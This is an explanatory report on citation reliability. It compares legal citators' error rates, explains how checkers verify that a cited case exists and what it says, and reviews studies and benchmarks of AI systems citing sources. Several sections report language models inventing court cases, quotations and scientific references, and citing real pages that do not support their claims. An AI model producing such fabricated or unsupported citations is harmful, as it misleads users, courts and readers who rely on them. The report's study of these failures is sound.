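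The comparison between the services therefore depends on ten pairs, which split six to four. If coin flips decided those pairs, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four. The percentages are lower than they would have been for all 31 pairs, because Kirschenfeld graded only those where the services differed. If both services were right in the 14 pairs he did not grade, Shepard's would score 25 of 31 (81%) and KeyCite 23 of 31 (74%).

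Kirschenfeld judged the Shepard's labels in a further 19 cases by the company's own definitions and found 14 accurate, or 74%. He could not run the same test on KeyCite because its phrases were undefined. He accepted that none of these results was conclusive and doubted that anyone could control for every variable.

### Hellyer's comparison of three services

Paul Hellyer, a reference librarian at William & Mary Law School, carried out a much larger comparison in 2018, the first to include BCite. He started with 73 published decisions that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit had issued in January 1984. Later courts had had more than thirty years to criticize, distinguish or overrule them. He collected the 357 citing relationships that at least one of the three services had marked as negative. He then read the later opinions, decided how they had treated the earlier cases, and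 compared his assessments with the services' labels.

Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about one-third of the negative relationships. BCite missed or mislabeled more than two-thirds.

The services also disagreed with one another, a finding that doesn't depend on Hellyer's judgment of which was right. All three recorded negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 relationships (15%), and they agreed in substance on the type of treatment in 40 (11%). Hellyer concluded, as quoted by Filevine, that a lawyer's results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using."

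The three-way figures probably make Shepard's and KeyCite look further apart than they were. When BCite missed a relationship, the three could not all agree on it, even if the other two matched. If Shepard's and KeyCite each got about a third of the negative relationships wrong, both must have been right on at least a third, even if they never made the same mistake, so they probably agreed with each other on well over 11%. A firm that subscribes to both would care more about that figure than about the three-way one.

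Hellyer allowed for differences of opinion by marking some relationships as ambiguous and sometimes accepting more than one label for a relationship. Demir and Canbaz had 329 relationships left after removing the ambiguous ones. Of the 239 they used to test language models, 46 had more than one acceptable label.

Their breakdown also gives a sense of what the services got wrong. In 156 of the 239 relationships (65%), an acceptable label was "distinguished" or a similar treatment that limits a case without cancelling it. Only 30 involved overruling or closely related treatment. In ten, Hellyer had judged that the later opinion was not negative, so at least one service had given a false warning. The 239 are not a random selection, because some opinions were missing from the free database that Demir and Canbaz used. Even so, the one-third error rate does not mean that the services missed a third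 of all overrulings.

The study has other limits. Its sample covers one court and one month, and Hellyer made the assessments himself. The 357 relationships come from only 73 decisions, about five each, so one misreading could produce several related errors, and the sample provides less independent evidence than 357 relationships from separate decisions would. KeyCite and BCite also began long after 1984 and had to catch up on many years of older opinions, so they may have scored lower than they would on recent decisions.

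According to LLRX, Hellyer sent his results to all three companies before publication, and his article describes and answers some of their criticisms. He also addressed the objection that he had simply preferred his own opinion to those of professional editors. He replied that for almost 90% of the negative labels he reviewed, at least one citator conflicted with another. He argued that if nobody could resolve those conflicts objectively, the labels would be only personal opinion, and a citator built on them could not be considered reliable.

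This is a strong answer to a publisher that markets its flags as settled fact. None of the three services had marked any of these relationships as open to interpretation. But Hellyer draws too sharp a line between reliable and idiosyncratic. Editors might almost always agree on whether a court had overruled a case, yet disagree on whether a skeptical paragraph counts as criticism. Hellyer's willingness to accept several labels for one relationship also suggests that the line is less sharp.

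### Missed treatment and mislabeled treatment

Hellyer's error rates combine missed negative treatments with mislabeled ones, which affect a lawyer differently. In an invented example, *Ortega v. Milne* overruled *Harlan v. Reed*. If a citator misses the treatment and has no negative entry for *Ortega*, the lawyer may see no warning at all. If it mislabels the treatment by listing *Ortega* as having "distinguished" *Harlan*, the lawyer sees a yellow flag and a link to *Ortega*, but may not open it because many sound cases have a yellow flag for being distinguished.

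A mislabeled overruling is therefore less dangerous than a missed one if the lawyer reads every negative citing case, but almost as dangerous if the lawyer stops only for red flags. An automated system that blocks red-flagged cases and lets yellow-flagged ones through will let the overruled case through after either error.

Hellyer acknowledged that the omissions involved unpublished opinions, which may matter less to lawyers. He thought the biggest problem at all three services was the editorial analysis, meaning that the citator had found the later opinion but described its effect wrongly. Two citators can describe the same case very differently. Shepard's recorded *Reed v. Reed*, one of Kirschenfeld's 17 pairs, as "overruled in part", while KeyCite recorded that a court had "declined to follow" it. Kirschenfeld accepted only the Shepard's label. KeyCite's phrase would suit a court in another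 state that had chosen not to follow the decision, whereas Shepard's uses its phrase only for the court that made the decision.

The most serious examples in Hellyer's sample were four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Each of the three services misidentified at least one of them, and one service described three of the four as something other than overruled. Liebert had assumed in 1999 that citators would have little trouble with overrulings. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that mistakes are not limited to cases where the treatment is mild or debatable. BCite had a much higher overall error rate, but the services could not be clearly ranked on the most serious errors because all three made some.

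A false warning, where a citator marks a neutral citation as negative, wastes the lawyer's time. The LLRX review suggests this may be a less serious mistake, assuming the researcher will open the flagged opinion and find nothing wrong. A lawyer in a hurry might instead drop a good case and use a weaker one.

### What a sample of flagged cases leaves out

Hellyer's sample comes from the three services' labels, so it leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed. Reading every opinion that cited the 73 decisions would have taken far longer.

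A sample built this way can greatly overstate recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it contains 300 truly negative relationships and one service labeled 200 of them correctly, for a measured recall of 67%. If there were another 50 that all three services missed, the service's true recall would be 200 out of 350, or 57%. If there were another 200, it would be 40%. The sample would look the same in each case, so measured recall is only an upper limit. Services that rely on similar cues in the text are likely to miss some of the same opinions, and none will list a change in the law that no later opinion mentions.

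A sample of flagged cases can still measure precision. Hellyer's sample includes every negative label that any of the three services attached to the 73 decisions, so a reader can check whether each one is correct.

Hellyer's sample cannot yield a general accuracy rate because it excluded all the citations that no service had marked as negative, most of which were probably harmless and correctly unflagged. Some companies have used it that way anyway. The legal research startup midpage.ai, promoting its own forthcoming citator in *Future Citators*, put the heading "Right 66% Of The Time?" above a summary of Hellyer's results. But if the 73 decisions had been cited 5,000 times, for example, and Shepard's had made 119 mistakes (a third of 357), it would have been wrong on about 2% of the citations, plus any that all three services missed. The 66% also doesn't measure how often a warning is right,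 which matters to a lawyer who sees one, or how often unflagged cases turn out to be bad, which matters to a lawyer who doesn't.

Kirschenfeld's sample has a similar bias, since every case in it already had a KeyCite flag and a warning from Bad Law Bot, Fastcase's phrase-searching program. Free Law Project (2025) instead built a test set of about 1,000 opinions, combining 149 that it had confirmed as overruled with randomly chosen ones that were not. This kind of set can show how often a checker raises false alarms about ordinary cases, but not how many overrulings everyone has missed, because it includes only overrulings that someone already knew about.

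### LexisNexis's own comparisons

LexisNexis compares Shepard's symbols with KeyCite's flags every year. For the 2025 comparison, it searched for insurance and construction cases from 2003 to 2023 and took the first 1,000 available on both platforms (LexisNexis, 2025). For the next comparison, it searched Westlaw in June 2026 for "admissibility of evidence" in cases from 2004 to 2024 and again took the first 1,000 shared cases (LexisNexis, *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite*, 2026). The table gives the share of cases with each kind of warning. The totals and KeyCite's yellow-flag share for 2025 were calculated from the published percentages.

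| Warning | Shepard's, 2025 | KeyCite, 2025 | Shepard's, 2026 | KeyCite, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No longer good law | 3.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Validity questioned | 0.5% | No such flag | 0.8% | No such flag |
| Other negative treatment | 16.3% | 14.4% | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| All warnings | 20.0% | 17.9% | 26.6% | 22.7% |

In 2026 the services gave their most serious warning to almost the same number of cases, with 26 red symbols in Shepard's and 24 red flags in KeyCite. This doesn't contradict Hellyer, because the warnings may have been on different cases. The published percentages are consistent with disagreement about anywhere from two cases, if all 24 were among the 26, to 50, if none were. The company compared symbols and did not report reading the opinions to see which symbols were right.

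The red category also includes reversals on appeal, which are the related opinions that a citator should find most easily. A good match on reversals would not imply a good match on cases overruled in other lawsuits.

LexisNexis draws a different conclusion from its comparisons. In 2026 Shepard's put a symbol on 98.7% of the cases, while KeyCite flagged 22.7%. Most of the difference comes from Shepard's green and blue symbols, which indicate positive treatment or useful analysis and have no KeyCite equivalent. If only warnings count, the figures are 26.6% for Shepard's and 22.7% for KeyCite. LexisNexis' advertisement *3x More Analysis with Shepard's* cites an earlier comparison, in which 94.4% of cases had a Shepard's symbol and 27.2% had a KeyCite flag, and presents this as "3x more accurate". A service could score 100% on that measure by putting a green symbol on every case in its database.

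The comparisons are more useful as a rough guide to how often a lawyer will meet a case that is no longer good law. The rate was about 3 in 100 in these two sets of search results, but it is about 15 in 100 in Free Law Project's test set, so the same checker's warnings would look more trustworthy on the test set. Suppose a checker catches 90% of overruled cases and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. About 89% of its warnings would be right if 15 in every 100 cases were overruled, but only about 58% would be right if 3 in 100 were.

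### How Shepard's can be reliable and still be wrong a third of the time

Spriggs and Hansford's favorable result and Hellyer's unfavorable one can both be correct, because the studies tested different things. Spriggs and Hansford examined whether Shepard's applied its own categories consistently. Hellyer examined whether it had recorded the negative treatment that he found in the opinions. Recoding labels can show where an editor chose the wrong one, but not which opinions are missing from the list.

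The mix of cases also affects the rate of agreement. Shepard's labels cover positive, neutral and negative treatment, while nearly all the treatments in Hellyer's sample were negative or had been labeled negative by one service. As a hypothetical example, suppose 850 of every 1,000 labels are routine ones such as "followed" and "explained", and a second reader would confirm 95% of those but only two-thirds of the other 150, which are negative. Overall agreement would be about 91%, which most researchers would call reliable, even though a third of the negative labels were in dispute. Spriggs and Hansford did find that reliability varied between categories. In Kirschenfeld's sample, Shepard's and KeyCite matched exactly on only one phrase, the mild and common "distinguished".

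Their readers also have different needs. A political scientist who studies thousands of opinions can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels if the errors don't lean in one direction, because they largely cancel out in an average, but a lawyer who cites one case needs the label on that case to be right.

Kirschenfeld checked 19 Shepard's labels against the company's own definitions, which is the closest the law librarians came to the political scientists' method. His 74% is lower than "quite reliable" suggests, but it is weak evidence that the labels had become worse since 2000, because there were so few cases and all of them came from a set that KeyCite had already flagged.

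No independent researcher appears to have repeated Hellyer's comparison since 2018. Demir and Canbaz relied on Taylor's study and Hellyer's when they reviewed the comparative studies of commercial citators in 2026. Filevine wrote in a September 2026 letter that its own testing agreed with the academic findings, but it gave no error rates and was promoting a competing product. The best independent error rates for Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite are at least eight years old and come from the later history of 73 decisions by a single court.

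## Checking that a cited source exists

The citator studies dealt with real cases, so researchers could start by checking how later courts had treated them, but a language model may cite a case that doesn't exist. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal trial court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

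Judge Castel attached a copy of the fake case *Varghese* to the sanctions opinion, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text into their databases and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). An existence check compares a citation with a database, so errors in the database can make the result wrong.

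### From a string of text to a case

A case citation contains several facts that a checker can test. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). This citation includes the parties' names, the volume (997), the series of court reports (F.2d), the first page (762), the court and year (10th Cir. 1993), and the pincite (767), which is the page that supports the writer's point.

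The checker first has to find the citation in the text and split it into its parts. It then searches a database for the volume, series and first page. Free Law Project (2024) runs a public service that does both for about fifty pages of text at a time, using CourtListener, its free collection of court opinions. The service rewrites "576 US 644" in the standard form "576 U.S. 644" before searching. Its documentation lists separate result codes for one match, several matches, no match and a series it doesn't recognize, as in "33 Umbrella 422". Another code covers requests that exceed the limit of 250 citations.

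A match shows only that some case begins on that page, so the checker still has to compare the name, court and year. Liu and colleagues describe a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case that begins on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation. A lawyer who followed the link would see the wrong name, but a program that checked only whether the citation led to a case would accept the fake one.

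If the writer quotes the case, the checker searches the opinion for the quoted words. One plaintiff in Colorado cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Chambers v. NASCO*, but quoted a sentence that does not appear in it. Letter-by-letter comparison would raise false alarms, because lawyers may alter a quotation if they mark the change, as in "[T]he" for "the". A looser comparison might miss small errors. For example, Liu and colleagues' software found "vesting authority" in place of "vesting of authority" in a brief filed before ChatGPT existed.

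Checking the pincite also requires a copy of the opinion that shows the page breaks. Free databases often lack them because commercial publishers created the page numbering. About a fifth of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' software retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

### How well models carry out the lookup

Existence is easier to check than support or standing because it requires the least interpretation. Two careful people who open the same volume will agree on which case begins on page 762, but the three big citators often disagreed about what a later court had done to a case.

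Liu and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs, added some legal summaries written by language models, and gave several models tools to search CourtListener and the web. The table shows what share of each kind of error three of the systems found, and how many of their warnings were right.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
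|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Name of a different case | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 79% | 72% |
| Misstated content | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Wrong pincite | 53% | 19% | 4% |
| Warnings that were right, all kinds | 41% | 17% | 76% |

The perfect scores in the first row come from an easy test. The researchers made up citations to series of court reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A program could reject these using only a list of real series. *Varghese* was harder to spot because it named a real court and a plausible year. The test doesn't show how often the models would catch a fake citation that gives a real series and a page where no case begins.

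The last row is less encouraging because most of GPT-5's and Gemini's warnings were wrong. Some of those warnings were about real cases that CourtListener did not have.

### Real cases that the database lacks

In August 2025, Demir and Canbaz searched CourtListener for the later opinions in 329 of Hellyer's citing relationships. All of the opinions were real, but the search found the text for only 239 relationships, or 73%. Some of the missing opinions were not in the collection. Others had only a LexisNexis number, which a free database often can't match to a case.

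Liu and colleagues had fewer failures with citations from federal appellate briefs. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of the 27,949 citations (about 10%), and most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Hellyer's list probably had more failures because it came from commercial citators, which cover many unpublished opinions.

If a database lacks even 10% of real cases, a failed lookup is weak evidence that a case is invented. Suppose a model writes 1,000 citations and invents 50 of them, while the database lacks 10% of the 950 real ones. The lookup will fail for all 50 invented cases and for 95 real ones, so only about a third of the failures are invented cases. If the database lacks 27% of the real cases, as in Demir and Canbaz's search, the share falls to about one in six.

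The assumed rate of invention is realistic. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents and found that the share of citations that were fake or had the wrong name fell from about 25% to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The later models tended to cite less famous cases than the earliest did, and a free database is more likely to lack an obscure case.

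A good checker keeps looking after the first search fails. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 33 and Claude Code 14. GPT-5 left another 33 undecided and confirmed 40 through other sources. For example, it could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* under its Westlaw number, but a web search found a federal court document that cited the same case and number.

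That is reasonable evidence for a 2006 case, but it will get weaker as more fake cases appear in court documents. Castel's opinion names *Varghese*, and so does a 2026 appeals court opinion about another lawyer's fake citations. A program that accepted any mention in a court document as proof that a case exists would classify *Varghese* as real.

Better public databases would help more than better models in checking that a cited source exists. Canada's free national collection, CanLII, is generally complete for cases decided after 2001, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that CourtListener grew from nearly ten million citations at the service's launch in 2024 to more than 18 million in November 2026.

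### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected court decisions about AI-fabricated material in a database since April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total counts decisions rather than fake citations. *Akins v. Ratliff* involved nine fabricated cases, while Charlotin's entry for *Fahey v. Wally's Las Vegas* lists five false quotations and no fabricated case. Other entries cover real cases that a party misrepresented or that a court had overturned.

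The legal data company Vaquill analyzed the list's 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain the citation, so an entry does not necessarily mean that a lawyer was punished.

The largest omission is fake citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not write about. Even the decisions that discuss fakes are hard to collect completely. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning notice on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

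The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Liu and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this, but the newest model it tested was GPT-5.1, from late 2025, and it used ChatGPT without a legal database. Lawyers may also have become better at removing fakes before filing, or judges may have grown tired of writing about them. The database can't separate these explanations because nobody knows how many filings used AI.

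### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers allow a better estimate because auditors can check every reference in a large collection instead of waiting for a judge to object. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. They found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

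Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from four archives. They searched for each title in two large indexes, used a language model to clean up the references they couldn't find and remove nonacademic items, and then tried Google Scholar for the rest. Some real references always fail such a search, so they measured the failure rate before ChatGPT and counted only later failures above that rate as invented. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts mostly physics, mathematics and computing papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science archive. They projected 146,932 invented references across the four archives for 2025.

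The two audits report very different numbers for biomedical papers. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in August 2025 alone. Topaz's team could test only references that carried an identifier, and Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how many of its detections were right but not how many fabrications it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if authors have started citing more real material that the indexes lack, but the excess was larger in fields where more authors appear to write with AI, which supports their explanation. Their estimate could also be too low, because they accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, and authors can copy a fake reference from one another.

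Parsing errors can invalidate an audit's findings. In January 2026, a study of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17% of their citations could not be traced. Its author, İlter, withdrew that figure in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that the software had read references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined article identifiers to the words after them. None of the 939 citations it had marked as "phantoms" was a fabrication. Of these, 652 were traceable works, and 208 matched no reference at all and were probably scraps of tables and captions.

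İlter then read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first audit had missed all 13, including nine in papers from which it had extracted no citations. The new rate is uncertain because 11 of the 13 came from two papers.

Nine of the fabrications mixed parts of real publications. One gave the correct arXiv identifier for the Self-Refine paper but an invented list of authors and a title that ended "with GPT-4". A checker that only followed the identifier would have confirmed the citation. Comparing titles also worked poorly, because eight of the 13 looked enough like a real work for the software to record a partial match.

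Requiring every detail to match would catch these mixtures, but it would also reject many flawed references to real works. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for orthopaedic guidelines. It classed 7% as fabricated, but only 49% were correct in every field, so a strict checker would have rejected about half the list.

İlter also recorded "not found" separately from "not checked", the label for searches that failed because a service refused or dropped the request. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of orthodontic advice from five models, counting failed requests as missing sources raised the measured problem rate from 74% to 90%.

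Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them.

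### Tests of the checking tools

Several free tools now check scientific reference lists. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five of them on 104 references they had verified by hand. Thirty-three of the references had problems, ranging from wrong identifiers to sources that nobody could find. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Problems found, of 33 | Real references flagged, of 71 | Warnings that were right |
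|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The warnings would be far less trustworthy in ordinary use, because problems would be much rarer than in the test, where almost a third of the references had them. If 40 of 10,000 references were invented, close to Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv, and Hallucinator performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 35 of them and flag more than 3,900 real references. These rates are rough because the test was small and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, but an editor still couldn't reject papers based on such warnings.

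The legal tools have less published evidence. Free Law Project offers a web page that looks up one citation at a time, the bulk service for developers, and a connector that lets AI assistants search CourtListener. Hicks, writing for the organization, says the lookup does not test whether a case supports the writer's point. Georgia Tech's Mellea Legal Requirements Checker attempts to check both that a case exists and that it supports the point. The students who built it tested it on 26 court filings with false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) calls the tool accurate but gives no figures for errors found, errors missed or false warnings.

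The largest of these legal tests comes from a vendor, Filevine (2026), whose own legal team ran its research product on 68 filings from federal cases in which judges had already imposed sanctions for invented or misused legal sources. Among the 2,073 citations, the team found 174 severe errors (about 8%) that the lawyers behind the filings had missed. That rate comes from filings already known to be bad, so it is weak evidence about ordinary briefs. Filevine's announcement doesn't report how many false warnings the product gave or how many errors it missed. It also combines invented cases with real cases that don't support the brief's claim, and Filevine describes the second kind as far more common.

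## Checking that a source supports the claim

Checking that a source exists can't catch real cases that are misused, which Filevine found to be far more common than invented ones. To catch them, a person or a program has to read the source and compare it with the claim. In published tests of AI systems, the share of citations that passed this comparison has ranged from under 20% to 94%, depending on the system, the task and how strictly the researchers scored it.

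### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), from a team at Google Research, proposed the definition that much later work builds on. A sentence s is "attributable to identified sources" if a typical reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is the passage that the system points to.

The reader first has to work out what the sentence means in context. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it answers, "He was 25 years old." The claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. If the cited passage gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968, it supports the claim even though it doesn't contain the number 25.

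How much reasoning a reader may add is a matter of judgment, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. Rashkin's team gives the example of a passage listing the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The passage supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if the reader knows that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all the times are for the cinema versions.

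Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out of the definition whether the source is true or trustworthy, which they thought other measures should cover. A perfect support check would therefore still pass *Harlan v. Reed*, the overruled case in the invented deposit example.

### Scoring three sentences and four citations

Early tests relied on people to judge whether a source supported a claim, as in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), a study of the first commercial AI search products. Human grading is expensive and hard to repeat, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically using a model trained to decide whether one text implies another.

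Write φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if passage *P* fully supports statement *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement *s* with a set of citations *C*, and for each citation *c* in that set:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0.

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and either φ(*c*, *s*) = 1 or φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 0; otherwise 0.

An answer's citation recall is the average score of its statements, and its citation precision is the average score of its citations. For precision, a citation gets credit if it supports the statement on its own or if the other citations would not support the statement without it. An extra source that also supports the statement does not lower precision, because people often cite more sources than they need.

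The answer below is invented, as are its sources.

| Sentence | Source cited | What the source contains | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord who does not itemize deductions within thirty days forfeits the deposit. | *Harlan v. Reed* | The rule as stated | 1 | 1 |
| (same sentence) | A newspaper article on rents | Nothing about deposits | | 0 |
| The rule covers furnished rooms and holiday lets. | A tenants' handbook | Furnished rooms only | 0 | 0 |
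| Tenants can sue in small-claims court. | The court's website | The claim as stated | 1 | 1 |

Recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The handbook supports half of its sentence but gets no credit, because ALCE credits a citation only if the whole sentence is fully supported. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a method for training research agents, uses a looser test of precision, in which a citation passes if it supports some key points of the statement. The handbook would pass, and precision would rise to 75% with no change to the answer.

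A test that compares a sentence with one source at a time could fail sources that support the sentence only in combination. Legal arguments often combine a statute with a case in this way. Suppose a statute sets the thirty-day limit and a court decision holds that breaking that limit forfeits the deposit. Neither supports the first sentence alone, but together they do, so ALCE would give both full credit.

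Gao and colleagues found that a system can also earn almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result word for word and citing it. They therefore scored fluency and correctness as well, which penalized the copied answers for being too long or missing much of what the question asked for.

In the ALCE study, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision on questions that Wikipedia could answer when it was given five retrieved passages. When it wrote from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, both scores fell to 26.7%, although the answers were nearly as correct. Saxena and colleagues later compared citing while writing with citing afterwards and found a trade-off between coverage and correctness. On open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, even the best systems in the ALCE study lacked full citation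 support about half the time.

### Research agents in 2025

Research agents are programs that run many searches and write a long report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, across 22 fields. Experienced specialists wrote the tasks, and the researchers based the mix of topics on what people had asked a chatbot with web search.

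To score citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted each claim with the web address cited for it, removed pairs that repeated the same fact from the same page, and judged whether the text of each remaining page supported its claim. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives citation accuracy as the average of *S*ₜ / *U*ₜ over all tasks, where *U*ₜ is the number of unique pairs from task *t* and *S*ₜ is the number of those pairs in which the page supports the claim. This is close to precision, since claims without citations aren't counted.

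The last column in this table is a rough calculation from the other two.

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 94% | 32 | 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 84% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81% | 111 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 | 12 |

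Gemini's accuracy was only nine points below Perplexity's, but someone checking its report would have had to find about 25 bad citations among nearly 140. Gemini's report also contained more than three times as many supported claims as Perplexity's. Which system is better depends partly on whether anyone will check the report. The lowest score of any system tested was 39%, for one of Perplexity's search models.

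These models are now old, and newer benchmarks measure different things. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) cites a successor, DeepResearch Bench II, that takes its grading rubrics from expert reports. DRACO, another 2026 benchmark, uses 100 tasks drawn from what people asked Perplexity. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas.

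### Working links to relevant pages that do not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, is the most detailed 2026 comparison. The team gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them to write reports with citations. They tested each citation by opening the link, then had a judge model check whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. These are the results for seven of the models.

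| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always worked and usually led to a page on the right subject, but fewer than half of its citations passed the last test. OSS-120B, an open model, had the lowest score of the 14 models, at 24%. A reader who only clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would still be reassured by any of them.

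Onweller and colleagues took many of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, but their results don't show that citations have become worse since then, because of how they counted failures. They counted a citation as a failure if the judge was uncertain, and they applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a citation supported only the last of four sentences, the other three could all count as failures. Applying the citation to the whole passage makes some sense, because readers often assume that it covers everything before it, but this counts missing citations together with wrong ones.

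The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. The published success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, can't come from 130 attempts, but they fit 30 questions per model. With so few questions, small differences between models mean little, although a gap as wide as 77% to 39% is harder to attribute to chance.

Onweller's team then varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The team thinks the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. This is plausible, but the results for GPT-5.4 are uneven. Its factual support score stayed between 35% and 38% from 50 calls to 100, then dropped by more than half at 150. With longer research, the models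 may also write more sentences that combine several findings, which no single page would fully support.

### News answers graded by journalists

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The study followed a smaller one by the BBC.

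The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

The 31% is a share of answers, so it can't be compared directly with the citation scores above. If each answer had five citations and each citation was sound 93% of the time, about 30% of answers would contain at least one bad citation. "Sourcing" is also broader than support. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists sourcing problems such as invented links, sources that are hard to access for checking, and stories credited to the wrong outlet after one publisher reprinted another's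 work. A citation to a reprinted story may support the claim word for word but still mislead the reader about who reported it.

### A source the model cited but may not have used

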